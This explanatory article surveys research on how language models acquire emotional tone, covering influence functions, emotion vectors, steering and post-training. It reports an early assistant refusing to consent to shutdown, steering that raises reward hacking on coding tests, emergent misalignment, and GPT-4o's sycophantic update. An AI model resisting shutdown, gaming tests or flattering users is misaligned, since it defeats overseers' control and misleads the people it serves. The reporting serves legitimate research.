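Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z, \theta)$ describes how the loss on the passage changes with the parameters, and so how training on the passage would adjust them. $\nabla_\theta f(\theta)$ describes how the answer's score changes with the parameters. The matrix $\mathbf{H}$ measures how sharply the loss on all the training data curves in each direction, and its inverse reduces adjustments that would make the model much worse on other text. A passage gets a high score if training on it would make the answer more likely. For a model with billions of parameters, $\mathbf{H}$ is far too large to invert exactly, so the team developed an approximation that needs less computation and worked for models of up to 52 billion parameters.

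One of their test cases was an answer from an early version of Anthropic's assistant. A user told it that an experiment was over and asked it to consent to being shut down. It refused, writing that it enjoyed living and learning and would prefer to continue.

For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passage was a scene from Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010: Odyssey Two*. In it, the ship's computer, Hal, says it enjoys working with people and asks why the crew must leave. One crew member wonders whether Hal is lonely. Another highly ranked passage described a man close to death in a desert. A separate search found a chronically ill person's account of a bad day, written as an argument between the parts of their body. These passages had few words in common with the answer, but like it, they were about wanting to go on living.

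By contrast, the most influential passages for a model with 810 million parameters included one about bishops in colonial America and one about a governing coalition in Israel. These passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the model's answer but were unrelated to its meaning. Larger models therefore seem to learn from passages with similar meaning, not just similar wording.

Grosse and colleagues found no nearly identical sentences in the training data, although their search favoured passages with overlapping words. The influence on a typical output was spread over many passages. They concluded that the model was imitating how characters behave, at a fairly abstract level, rather than copying text. The man in the desert isn't an AI, so if his story contributed to the answer, the model had applied a human survival instinct to a computer.

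They also found that a passage had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. If the same holds for tone, a forum thread in which a condolence follows the news of a death should teach a model to console people much more effectively than one in which the condolence comes first.

The method has serious weaknesses, many of which the paper acknowledges. The answer came from a fine-tuned assistant, but the calculations used pretrained models, so they couldn't detect any influence from fine-tuning. The team searched only a fraction of the training data and considered only some of the model's parameters. Influence functions also approximate small changes around the finished model, so they may miss much of what happened earlier in training. The Hal passage is better seen as an example of the kind of text that mattered than as the cause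 of the answer.

Later research has tested whether passages found in this way can produce the behaviour. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open-weight models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice until the models also gave harmful answers on other subjects. The researchers then looked for changes in the strength of features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. Features for sarcasm and manipulation had strengthened and features for empathetic language had weakened, so the change affected tone as well as content.

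Amplifying a single feature in a well-behaved model could turn as many as 62% of its answers harmful, compared with at most 35% after the harmful fine-tuning. The researchers then ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated the important features. The top documents included many stories about villains and domination, much as the persona selection model would predict.

However, fine-tuning models on these documents didn't reliably make them behave harmfully, while fine-tuning them on questions and answers that another model had written from the same material did. The researchers conclude that related subject matter isn't enough, and that the form of the text or its machine-written phrasing also matters. This means a passage can closely match a behaviour without being able to produce it by itself. The stories could still be the original source of the features, because fine-tuning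 a finished assistant on a story is very different from pretraining a model on millions of them. The million documents were also a stand-in for the models' real training data, which is undisclosed.

The position paper *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that data attribution is distinctively valuable because it explains why certain data matters. It warns that the passages that have influenced a model most so far aren't necessarily the best ones to train it on next. Similarly, a list of influential sad stories would help explain a model's tone, but a developer couldn't use it to tell what would happen if the stories were missing.

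### How well the explanation holds up

Models make some mistakes that are very unlike human ones. They have said that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, even though they could solve much harder maths problems, and have miscounted the letters in "strawberry". When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that this was correct, answered that it was incorrect, then reversed itself and apologised.

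Anthropic's researchers compare such mistakes to those of a novelist. A novelist whose character says that water boils at 50°C may not know the right temperature. Likewise, a model may be simulating a competent, human-like Assistant but lack the ability to do it well. This explanation is plausible for mistakes in counting letters. But it also makes the theory harder to refute, because behaviour that isn't human-like can be treated as a failed attempt at being human-like rather than as evidence against the theory.

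The insecure-code result raises a similar problem. Most people who write insecure code are careless or inexperienced, not malicious. If training on such code had made models sloppy but harmless, the theory could have explained that too. The examples did contain unusually blatant security flaws, which makes malice a more natural inference. Even so, explaining a surprising result afterwards supports a theory less than a correct prediction that could have failed.

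One such prediction is that a base model will already contain representations of personas that the finished assistant uses. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues tested this in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) on Olmo 3, whose developers released copies of the model from many points in pretraining. They studied four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. For each trait, they prompted the model to write about a character who had it and one who had an opposite trait, then calculated the difference between the model's average internal activations in the two cases. They then tested whether adding this difference to the activations while the model wrote made its text show more of the trait.

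The method worked after only 0.22% of pretraining, or roughly 13 billion tokens. The differences the team calculated from these early copies also changed the output of the post-trained assistant, so post-training had kept representations that formed long before it began. The traits developed at different rates, and humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. The team got broadly similar results with a second model, Apertus. These results are good independent support for the theory, but only two of the four traits, impoliteness and humour, directly concern tone, and none is an emotion. Anthropic's study of emotion concepts found comparable patterns for individual emotions.

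The persona selection model may be incomplete. Anthropic's researchers are unsure whether post-training also gives a model goals of its own, separate from those of any character it plays. In one experiment, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message that stopped just before revealing the result of a coin toss. Heads would lead to a simple probability problem, and tails to a request for help with poisoning a city's water supply. The model gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, the base model typically gave the two outcomes nearly equal probabilities. Post-training had changed how the model continued the user's words, not just the Assistant's. This might be the Assistant's preferences affecting text outside its own turns, or it might be something that the theory doesn't cover.

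The theory could also become less accurate as post-training grows. Developers expanded post-training substantially during 2025. The researchers had not noticed this making the theory less useful, but they think it might in future.

The evidence from inside models may also be biased. Researchers have found many representations that an assistant shares with its base model. For example, a feature for panic became active in Claude 3.5 Haiku both when it faced a threat of shutdown and when it processed stories about panicking people. But Anthropic's researchers point out that such shared representations may be easier to interpret than new ones that form during post-training. If so, researchers will find the shared ones more often than the new ones and overestimate how much an assistant takes from pretraining.

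Researchers have found some new representations in models after post-training, though in one study these made up less than 1% of the total. They include features for refusing requests and for answering questions about the model's own emotions. Post-training may therefore influence how a chatbot answers when someone asks whether it has feelings more than it influences the sympathy it expresses to someone whose dog has died.

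## What happens inside the model when it writes emotionally?

A model that is good at predicting an angry customer's next sentence probably keeps some record of her anger. Researchers look for such records in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes text. The model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer adjusts a long list of numbers for that token. Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight model from Google, has 46 layers and uses 4,608 numbers for each token.

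Many concepts correspond to a direction, which is a particular pattern of increases and decreases across the whole list of numbers. A single number rarely means much by itself. An emotion vector is the direction for the concept of one emotion, such as the "loving" pattern that became active when a user wrote that everything was terrible.

### How to compute an emotion vector

In April 2026, Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published the most detailed study of emotion vectors. They computed a vector in Claude Sonnet 4.5 for each of 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless".

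1. They had the model write short stories about a character feeling each emotion. There were 12 stories on each of 100 topics, such as a delayed flight or an eviction notice, which makes 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 in all. The prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the feeling through behaviour, dialogue and the like.
2. They ran the stories through the model and averaged its activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. Averaging again over all the stories for emotion $e$ gave a single list of numbers, $\bar{h}_e$.
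3. They subtracted the average across all the emotions:

$$v_e = \bar{h}_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{k=1}^{171} \bar{h}_k.$$

4. They ran emotionally neutral dialogues through the model and found the main directions in which its activations varied, enough to account for half of the variance. They then removed these directions from every emotion vector, because variation in neutral text can't be due to emotion.

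The third step removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short pieces of English fiction. As an invented example, suppose the list had only two entries and there were only three emotions. If the averages were (6, 2) for sad stories, (6, 8) for happy ones and (3, 2) for angry ones, the overall average would be (5, 4). Subtracting that from the sad average gives a "sad" vector of (1, −2), which represents only how sad stories differ from the rest.

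To measure how active a vector is at a given token, researchers can compare its direction with that of the activations $h$, using cosine similarity:

$$\cos(h, v) = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert h \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}.$$

A value of 1 means that the two point the same way, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

The vectors connect directly to tone. The team calculated which tokens each vector would make more likely if it fed straight into the model's final prediction. The "sad" vector favoured "grief", "tears" and "lonely", while the "desperate" vector favoured "urgent" and "bankrupt".

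Vectors for similar emotions also point in similar directions. The vectors differ most in valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is. They also differ substantially in arousal, or intensity, which separates "outraged" from "nostalgic". For 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier psychological study, the vectors' positions correlated with the human ratings at 0.81 for valence and 0.66 for arousal.

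### Responses to situations that don't name the emotion

A vector that responded only to words like "sad" would be no better than a word-counting dictionary. To rule this out, the team wrote twelve messages that suggested an emotion without naming it. In one, the user's dog had died that morning after fourteen years, and the user didn't know what to do with the dog's things. In another, someone was breaking into the user's apartment and the user's phone was almost dead.

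The researchers measured the vectors at the colon after the label "Assistant", just before the reply. Messages about loss or threat raised the "sad" and "afraid" vectors, and good news raised "happy" and "proud". All twelve messages activated the "loving" vector, which fits the Assistant's habit of replying sympathetically to almost everything.

In a second test, the user wrote about taking Tylenol, a brand of paracetamol, for back pain, and the team varied only the dose, from safe to dangerous. In a related version, the user felt great, reported that all the pain was gone and asked for help getting more. When the dose was 8,000 milligrams instead of 1,000, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers. The early layers showed no clear difference, presumably because a digit has no emotional content until the model combines it with the words around it.

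This is strong evidence that the vectors depend on meaning, since the two messages were otherwise identical. The user sounds equally cheerful in both, so the "terrified" vector must have been responding to the danger, not the user's expressed mood.

### Steering

These tests show that the vectors become active in the right places, but not that they affect what the model does. Steering tests this by adding a vector to the activations while the model runs:

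$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where $h$ is the original list of activations, $v$ is the emotion vector and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the activations away from the emotion. Anthropic gives strengths relative to the typical size of the activations, so a strength of 0.5 adds a vector half as long as the average activation vector at that layer.

Steering with an emotion vector made the model's text express the corresponding emotion. To test whether the vectors also influenced the model's choices, the researchers listed 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. They asked the model which activity it would prefer in every possible pair, presenting each pair in both orders, and converted the 4,032 answers into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess.

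Before any steering, an activity's score correlated with how strongly the activity activated the "blissful" vector (0.71) and the "hostile" vector (−0.74). The team then added an emotion vector at the tokens describing half of the activities and left the other half unsteered. Steering with "blissful" raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the standard Elo scale, an activity that had been an even choice would be chosen 77% of the time after a gain of 212 points and 15% of the time after a loss of 303.

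The researchers repeated this with 35 vectors. The more closely a vector had tracked the original preferences, the more it changed them when added, with a correlation of 0.85. This makes it unlikely that the results for "blissful" and "hostile" were flukes. But the steering strength was 0.5, five times the maximum in the team's tests of misbehaviour. The experiment therefore shows that the vectors can influence choices, but not how much they do so in ordinary use.

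The vectors also affected reward hacking, in which a model passes a programming test by exploiting a loophole instead of solving the problem. Increasing the steering strength from −0.1 to 0.1 raised the rate from about 5% to about 70% with the "desperate" vector and lowered it from about 65% to about 10% with the "calm" vector.

### The same vectors for every speaker

On the evidence so far, these vectors could represent only the Assistant's own emotions, and the model could use something else to understand other people's. To test this, the researchers used dialogues between a human and an AI assistant in which each character had a randomly chosen emotion, such as an excited human talking to a melancholy assistant. They computed new vectors for each character's emotion, once from that character's own lines and once from the other character's lines.

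The vectors for the human's and the Assistant's emotions in their own lines were very similar. Relabeling the two speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2" hardly changed the vectors. The vectors from the original stories about fictional characters were similar too. The model therefore seems to use much the same representation of sadness for a sad user, a sad character in a novel and an Assistant writing a sad reply.

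The model also has a second set of vectors for the emotion of whoever isn't currently speaking. These are organised like the first set but point in almost unrelated directions. They let the model keep track of a user's anger while it writes a calm reply, and they also seem to partly represent how the current speaker might react. Neither set is specific to the Assistant.

The Assistant doesn't simply copy the user's mood, even though the model uses the same vectors for both. In eight conversations where the user's and the Assistant's emotions should differ, the vectors' activity at the end of the user's message had a correlation of only 0.11 with their activity just before the reply. In one, for example, the user had been having sharp chest pains for weeks but was sure they were nothing to worry about. In all eight, the "loving" vector became more active when the Assistant's turn began. Activity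 at that point also predicted the emotional content of the reply better (a correlation of 0.87) than activity at the end of the user's message did (0.59).

### No lasting mood

The emotion vectors mostly follow the emotion that is relevant to the current phrase or the words about to come, as one would expect if the model learned them to predict text. Human emotions last longer. A person who has just received terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence.

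Earlier events still matter when they affect what comes next. One test had two versions, in which a user said that things had been either really hard or really good lately, then described the same big party for a tenth wedding anniversary. The "happy" vector still differed between the versions in the later layers, especially just before the reply, when the model had to produce either congratulations or something more careful.

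The researchers then searched for a lasting emotional state directly. They trained a classifier on dialogues in which characters expressed an emotion, hid it or talked about something unrelated. It identified the emotion well above chance in new dialogues of the same kinds. On ordinary documents, however, it responded most strongly to passages with little discernible emotion, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. (The search did turn up vectors for emotions that a character conceals.)

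A lasting state could still exist in a form these methods miss. But a model doesn't need one to keep a consistent tone, because its attention mechanism can retrieve information from earlier tokens whenever it is useful. A reply may stay gentle for five paragraphs because the model repeatedly recomputes, from the conversation so far, that a gentle tone fits. This could also explain the mood-induction experiments. As long as the distressing story remains in the conversation, the model can use it at every token.

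### Evidence from other models

In the main study, Claude wrote the stories that the researchers used to find emotion vectors in Claude, so some of what the vectors capture could be its habits as a fiction writer. The published sample stories include some stock gestures. In two of the five "nervous" stories the character wipes sweaty palms on their jeans, and in two of the five "surprised" ones somebody's jaw goes slack. The researchers also studied only one model, and they work for the company that sells it. Outsiders can't repeat the steering experiments on Claude because they don't have access to its parameters.

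Independent researchers have applied the method to open-weight models. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, followed the published procedure as closely as possible on the base version of Gemma 2 27B. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) studied two smaller models and had each write a set of stories, to separate the effects of the stories from those of the model. The table shows how well the main direction of variation matched valence.

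| Study | Model | Author of the stories | Correlation with valence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 |
| Hollowell | Gemma 2 27B (base) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 |
| *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* | Apertus-8B | Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B | up to 0.76 |
| *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* | Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B | up to 0.83 |

Valence therefore appears in models from several developers. Arousal replicates less reliably. Hollowell found a correlation of 0.67, almost the same as in Claude, but didn't count it as a successful replication because it appeared only in the later layers and with all 171 emotions included.

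This version of Gemma is a base model, so its emotion vectors must come from pretraining. Anthropic likewise found that post-training changed how active the vectors were but largely preserved the overall pattern.

Hollowell also found reasons to be cautious in interpreting the arrangement of the vectors. Much of it was already present in the fixed lists of numbers that Gemma assigns to tokens before the first layer. At that point the correlation with valence was 0.48, and only arousal depended mainly on later processing. A sensible arrangement of emotions could therefore reflect little more than which words occur together. The dose test and the steering experiments are better evidence that the model uses emotion concepts.

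Even the text that activates a vector most can mislead readers about what the vector represents. At least 52% of Gemma's vectors peaked on tokens with no conceptual content. When a document contained the emotion word itself, the peak fell on that word only 6.1% of the time. Peaks on tokens without conceptual content may be meaningless, or the model may be storing a summary of the preceding passage there. Earlier research found that models summarise sentiment at punctuation marks.

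*AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used words that people associate with 26 emotions in English and Chinese, rather than model-written stories, and identified the features these words activated in versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3. The features were again organised by valence and arousal. Some of the grouping was built in, because the researchers had given their mapping software the emotion labels. The features also predicted how people in large surveys had rated individual words, which is more convincing evidence. Steering with the features changed the emotional tone of the models' output, so the link between emotion concepts and tone isn't unique to Claude.

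### Emotion circuits

A vector describes a pattern in the activations but doesn't show which parts of the model produce it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, tried to find those parts in Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta. They wrote 160 everyday scenarios, each with a good, a neutral and a bad outcome, and instructed the model to respond to every outcome in six emotions: anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise and disgust. They compared the six responses to each outcome, which let them separate the emotion from the subject.

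They then looked for the neurons and attention heads that contributed most to each emotion's vector. A neuron is a small unit that adds its own fixed pattern to the activations, and an attention head brings in information from earlier tokens. Switching off the top two to four neurons in each layer sharply weakened the emotion, and switching off many more weakened it only slightly further. The researchers combined the most important components across all the layers into an "emotion circuit" of about 560 components for each emotion.

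| Method, in Llama 3.2 3B | Replies with the intended emotion |
|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 98.96% |
| Steering with an emotion vector | 91.22% |
| Strengthening the circuit | 99.65% |

Strengthening the circuit worked barely better than telling the model to reply in anger or sadness. But the circuit helps explain how the model writes emotionally, because strengthening this small fraction of the model produced the emotion without any instruction.

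Steering was less reliable in a second model, Qwen2.5 7B. It worked for happiness and surprise more than 92% of the time but for the four negative emotions less than 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest that safety training made the model resist negative emotion. But an instruction in the prompt produced anger in 96% of replies, so the model could express it. The steering may instead have used the wrong strength or layers.

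The evidence that particular attention heads matter was also weaker in Qwen. For five of the six emotions, switching off one randomly chosen head in each layer reduced the emotion score more than switching off the top-ranked head did. The evidence for particular neurons was much stronger, since switching off random ones had little effect.

Wang and colleagues show experimentally how a model generates emotional tone, but not where it learned to do so. They conclude that emotions in models are stable internal mechanisms rather than "mere surface reflections of training data." This contrast is misleading, because training on human text could produce the mechanisms.

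### Representing an emotion and having one

Anthropic found what it calls "functional emotions", which are patterns of expression and behaviour modelled on people's and driven by representations of emotion concepts. None of the experiments tested for subjective experience.

Neuroscientist Nicole Rust finds the functional definition reasonable. In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?*, she compares it to memory. We say that a laptop has memory even though nobody thinks it experiences anything when it retrieves a photograph. She takes the steering results as evidence that the emotion patterns help shape Claude's behaviour and aren't just by-products of its training, though she would prefer a word other than "emotion".

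In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) think even calling Claude's emotions "functional" is an overstatement. When people are afraid, their attention narrows, they decide faster and their bodies prepare to act. Goldenberg and Gross argue that Claude's vectors change its output without reorganising its processing in this way. They also point out that brain-imaging studies have failed to find a consistent pattern of activity for each human emotion, so a consistent "fear" vector looks to them more like a learned concept of fear than an emotional state.

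The point about consistency is weaker than it sounds, because averaging 1,200 stories will produce a single vector for fear however much the stories vary. Attention gives different weights to earlier tokens depending on the text, and the main study didn't report whether emotion vectors change those weights. Still, the psychologists' interpretation is safer. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) similarly describes the best evidence as being about emotion concepts, not complete emotions.

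### What this means for removing the tone

If the same vectors represent a user's fear and give a reply its fearful tone, removing them would affect both. Anthropic warns that suppressing all representations of negative emotion might produce models that fail to recognise or respond to concerning situations. For example, when a user cheerfully reported taking 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, the "terrified" vector became active while the model was still processing the message. A model without that vector might respond to the user's cheerful tone and miss the overdose.

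The researchers did not test this by removing the vectors, but *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) describes an experiment that did, in a model that processes images as well as text. Removing the parts of the activations along six emotion vectors reduced the model's accuracy at recognising emotions from 99.3% to 81.4% on one set of images and from 98.6% to 78.1% on another. Removing a single vector reduced accuracy less. The model still recognised most of the emotions, so it must have used other information too. The loss might be larger or smaller for emotions in text, which are often harder to recognise than a smile.

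More selective changes may be possible. A developer could suppress the Assistant's own emotional expression while preserving some of its ability to recognize the user's emotions, since the model has separate vectors for the other speaker's emotion. In Llama, the circuits for different emotions shared few neurons but many more attention heads, so a developer might be able to weaken anger without affecting sadness much. None of these studies tested whether a model altered in this way would still respond well to a distressed user.

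Filtering the training data would be much less selective. A forum thread where someone describes a bereavement and others console them teaches a model both what grief looks like and how people respond to it. A developer who filters out the thread to remove the second lesson also removes the first.

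## How much of the tone comes from pretraining and how much from later training?

Whether a developer would have to remove emotional text from the training data depends partly on which stage of training produces the tone. If the judges in post-training rewarded cheerful replies, a company that wants less cheer can change the judges and keep the same pretraining text. A tone learned in pretraining may be harder to remove, because it is tied to the model's understanding of emotion.

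Even so, post-training can weaken habits from pretraining as well as strengthen them.

### Why the two contributions multiply

Preference training starts with a model that can already write in many tones, and rewards some of its replies more than others. DPO and many related methods also discourage the model from moving too far from its starting point. Under those two pressures, the ideal probability of a reply $y$ to a message $x$ is

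$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the probability before this stage, $r$ is the reward, $\beta$ sets how strongly the method discourages change, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

In the invented example of the dog owner's forum post, a base model replied with sympathy 80% of the time, or odds of 4 to 1. Suppose judges prefer sympathy, and sympathetic replies earn a reward $3\beta$ higher than other replies. Training then multiplies the odds by $e^3$, or about 20, and the model replies with sympathy about 99% of the time. This could explain why assistants console people more consistently than people console each other. If the judges disliked sympathy equally strongly, the model would reply with sympathy about 17% of the time.

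Asking what percentage of a model's sympathy came from pretraining makes little sense, because reinforcement learning multiplies the odds that pretraining set for each reply. A reply that starts at zero probability stays there whatever its reward. Supervised fine-tuning is less constrained, since it can train a model on replies the model would almost never have written.

### Frustration in base models and assistants

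The most direct comparison of pretraining and later training concerns frustration rather than warmth. *Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) investigated why Google's Gemma and Gemini models sometimes express despair when they fail at a task. The researchers gave nine models from several developers questions such as unsolvable number puzzles, then told them two to seven times that the answer was wrong. Most of the rejections were neutral, but some were angry, disappointed or sarcastic. Other conversations used factual questions, requests for an opinion, or real users' messages from WildChat.

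Claude Sonnet 4 scored 4,000 responses from each model on a 0–10 scale for how strongly they expressed frustration, despair or self-criticism.

| Score | Typical response |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Apologises for failing and tries again systematically |
| 3–4 | Gives up and describes itself as deeply frustrated |
| 5–6 | Asks why its brain is struggling and calls the situation horrible |
| 7–8 | Apologises repeatedly, partly in capitals, and gives up |
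| 9–10 | Announces that it is breaking down, then becomes incoherent |

More than 70% of Gemma 3 27B's eight-turn conversations reached a score of 5 or more, which the researchers counted as high, compared with less than 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Gemma's average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth, so a single-question test would have missed most of the problem.

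All three researchers did this work at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme, and a Claude model scored the responses from models made by Anthropic's competitors. But GPT-5-mini rescored 260 of the responses, and 78% of its scores were within one point of Claude's.

These figures describe finished assistants. Base models can't easily take the same test, because they haven't learned to answer in a chat. The researchers therefore gave each model the beginning of an answer to continue. They took these openings from 20 highly frustrated answers by the Gemma assistant, half to number puzzles and half to text questions, and cut each answer where emotional language first appeared. They also cut the puzzle answers after 20 tokens, which gave them neutral openings. Claude then paraphrased the openings to make them sound less like Gemma.

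The base and assistant versions of Gemma, Qwen 2.5 and OLMo, all with 27 to 32 billion parameters, continued each opening 50 times. The judge scored only the new text.

The three base models expressed similar amounts of frustration. None averaged more than 1.5 on the puzzles. On the text questions, the averages ranged from 1.5 for Qwen to 2.3 for OLMo, and 5% of Qwen's continuations, 8% of Gemma's and 14% of OLMo's received high scores.

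The assistants were much less alike. Post-training had increased frustration in Gemma and reduced it in Qwen and OLMo. The Gemma assistant produced high frustration in 6% of continuations from the neutral openings, compared with 2% for its base model. The Qwen and OLMo assistants produced none.

The three developers' base models showed much the same tendency despite being trained on different corpora, which supports the claim that models learn this emotional tone from human text. The differences between the assistants show how much post-training can change that tendency. OLMo's base model was the most prone to high frustration on text questions, yet its assistant was calmer than Gemma's.

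The exact percentages are less reliable than the direction of the changes. The test used 50 continuations of each of ten neutral openings, so 6% is about 30 continuations and 2% is about ten, and a couple of unusual puzzles could account for many of them. The openings also came from answers in which the Gemma assistant had already become frustrated, so the test was more likely to find frustration in that model than in the others. But this selection doesn't explain why the Qwen and OLMo assistants expressed less frustration than their own base models.

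Soligo and colleagues couldn't identify what had increased Gemma's expressed frustration because they had no access to the details of its post-training. They suggest studying OLMo, whose training is public, to find out what reduced frustration in that model. They also found that a small amount of DPO removed most of the frustration Gemma expressed.

### Emotion vectors before and after post-training

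In Claude Sonnet 4.5, post-training moved the tone in a different direction. Anthropic gave the base model and the post-trained model the same neutral and emotionally challenging prompts. It then measured the activity of the emotion vectors just before each reply, a point at which this activity predicts the reply's tone well.

The vectors that were most active in the base model were usually the most active in the assistant too. The correlation was 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on challenging ones. Squared, these figures mean that the base model's activity can account for about 69% and 45% of the variation in the assistant's activity, respectively. The assistant therefore kept much of the base model's pattern, but less of it on challenging prompts, where tone matters most.

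Post-training increased the activity of vectors for restrained, low-energy states such as "brooding", "reflective", "vulnerable" and "gloomy", and decreased it for more outward states such as "playful", "exuberant", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful". The changes on neutral prompts correlated at 0.90 with those on challenging prompts, though they were somewhat larger on the challenging ones. Post-training therefore seems to have made the Assistant more subdued in general, rather than teaching it a separate response to each difficult subject.

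The researchers published some of the replies. When a user called the model basically perfect, the base model wrote that it was flattered but had flaws, while the assistant disagreed more bluntly and wrote that such praise made it "a bit uncomfortable". When a user asked how it felt about being retired, the base model wrote that it would accept the decision, while the assistant wrote that, if it had anything like continuous experience, there was "something unsettling about obsolescence".

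A third user said they had stopped talking to most people because the AI understood them better. The "loving" and "empathetic" vectors were highly active in both the base model and the assistant. The base model wrote that it was honoured by the user's trust before expressing concern, whereas the assistant expressed concern immediately. On this prompt, the base model was already sympathetic, and post-training mainly made the sympathy less flattering.

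The base model's preferences among the 64 activities used in the steering experiment also correlated highly with the assistant's, but the assistant chose harmful and unsafe activities less often.

This comparison assumes that each vector means the same thing in both models. Anthropic used one set of vectors for both and didn't test whether post-training had changed the directions, though earlier work on Sonnet 4.5 suggested that representations remain stable through post-training. If some directions did change, a shift in how the model represents gloom would appear in the analysis as a change in the amount of gloom.

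Anthropic also looked at which situations activated the vectors during reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that has a model attempt tasks and makes its more successful attempts more likely. Most of the activity came from emotional material in the task, such as a role-play, but some came from the Assistant's response to its own difficulties. For example, the "panicked" vector became active when the Assistant searched for a user's account, found nothing and wrote "Oh no!"

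This suggests how post-training could strengthen an emotional habit that nobody chose. Reinforcement learning often rewards an attempt as a whole, so if attempts that contain an exclamation happen to succeed, training can make the exclamation more likely along with the useful steps. It is not known whether anything like this happened to Gemma.

### When emotional steering begins to work

Comparing a base model with an assistant shows only two points in a long process. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, CrystalCoder, saved throughout its training, to find out when steering with an emotion direction starts to change what the model writes.

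The researchers first fine-tuned each copy lightly on the same dialogue data, because the raw copies rarely produced usable replies. One base model answered an insult with what looked like an album announcement. They then gave each copy pairs of short scenarios, one suggesting the target emotion and the other a different emotion, and found the main direction in which its activations differed between the two. They added this direction to the activations in the model's top ten layers, and ChatGPT rated the emotional intensity of the resulting text.

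Steering towards anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, when it quickly became effective. Before the 48% point, the supposed anger direction was mostly noise. Steering towards fear also began to work relatively early, while steering towards sadness, surprise and disgust began to work later and had only weak effects even at the end.

The model could express anger when a prompt called for it before steering could produce anger, so learning to write in an emotion and developing a clean internal direction for it are separate steps. These copies were lightly fine-tuned, which puts them between base models and assistants. But they all had the same fine-tuning, so the differences between them should come mostly from pretraining.

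The 68% figure is unlikely to apply to other models. In the persona study of Olmo 3, steering with traits such as impoliteness worked after only 0.22% of pretraining. That study used a different model, concepts and method of finding the directions, any of which could explain part of the gap. She and colleagues also used the same steering strength for every copy, although they found that the best strength varied considerably between models, so the wrong strength may explain some early failures. Their rating method may also have favoured later copies, because ChatGPT used the steered output of the fully fine-tuned model as its example of a score of 10. They studied only one other model, Amber, which was the same size and showed similar internal patterns.

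Although a usable direction for anger appeared late, it became clearer gradually over a long stretch of pretraining. The model therefore didn't necessarily learn about anger from the text it was training on at that point, and a developer who filtered only the text from around the 68% mark would probably not prevent the direction from forming.

### How preference training adds warmth and flattery

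OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is a well-documented case of post-training changing a commercial assistant's tone. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how, after supervised fine-tuning, the company uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. How the company weights these signals affects the kind of assistant that results.

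An example with invented numbers shows how changing the weights given to two signals can favour flattery. A user shares a mediocre business plan, and the model writes one honest reply and one flattering one. The main signal rates each reply's overall quality, and the second predicts how much the user will like it.

| Reply | Main signal | User approval | Total with weights of 80% and 20% | Total with weights of 50% and 50% |
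|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

Training favours honesty with the first set of weights and flattery with the second, even though neither signal's rating of either reply has changed.

The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user ratings had probably made the problem worse because they can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had attributed the "overly supportive but disingenuous" replies to too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

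Besides complimenting users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Rewarding a model for pleasing users can apparently produce anger as well as warmth, if angry users like having someone agree with them.

OpenAI's pre-launch tests had not revealed the problem. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but the launch process included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company released the update anyway. It finished the release on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

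OpenAI had therefore produced two assistants with noticeably different tones, and it attributes the difference mainly to rewards, not to a new pretraining corpus. This is strong evidence that post-training can control how much a model flatters people. However, several things changed at once, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up signal. Restoring the old version also doesn't show that more training would have fixed the new one.

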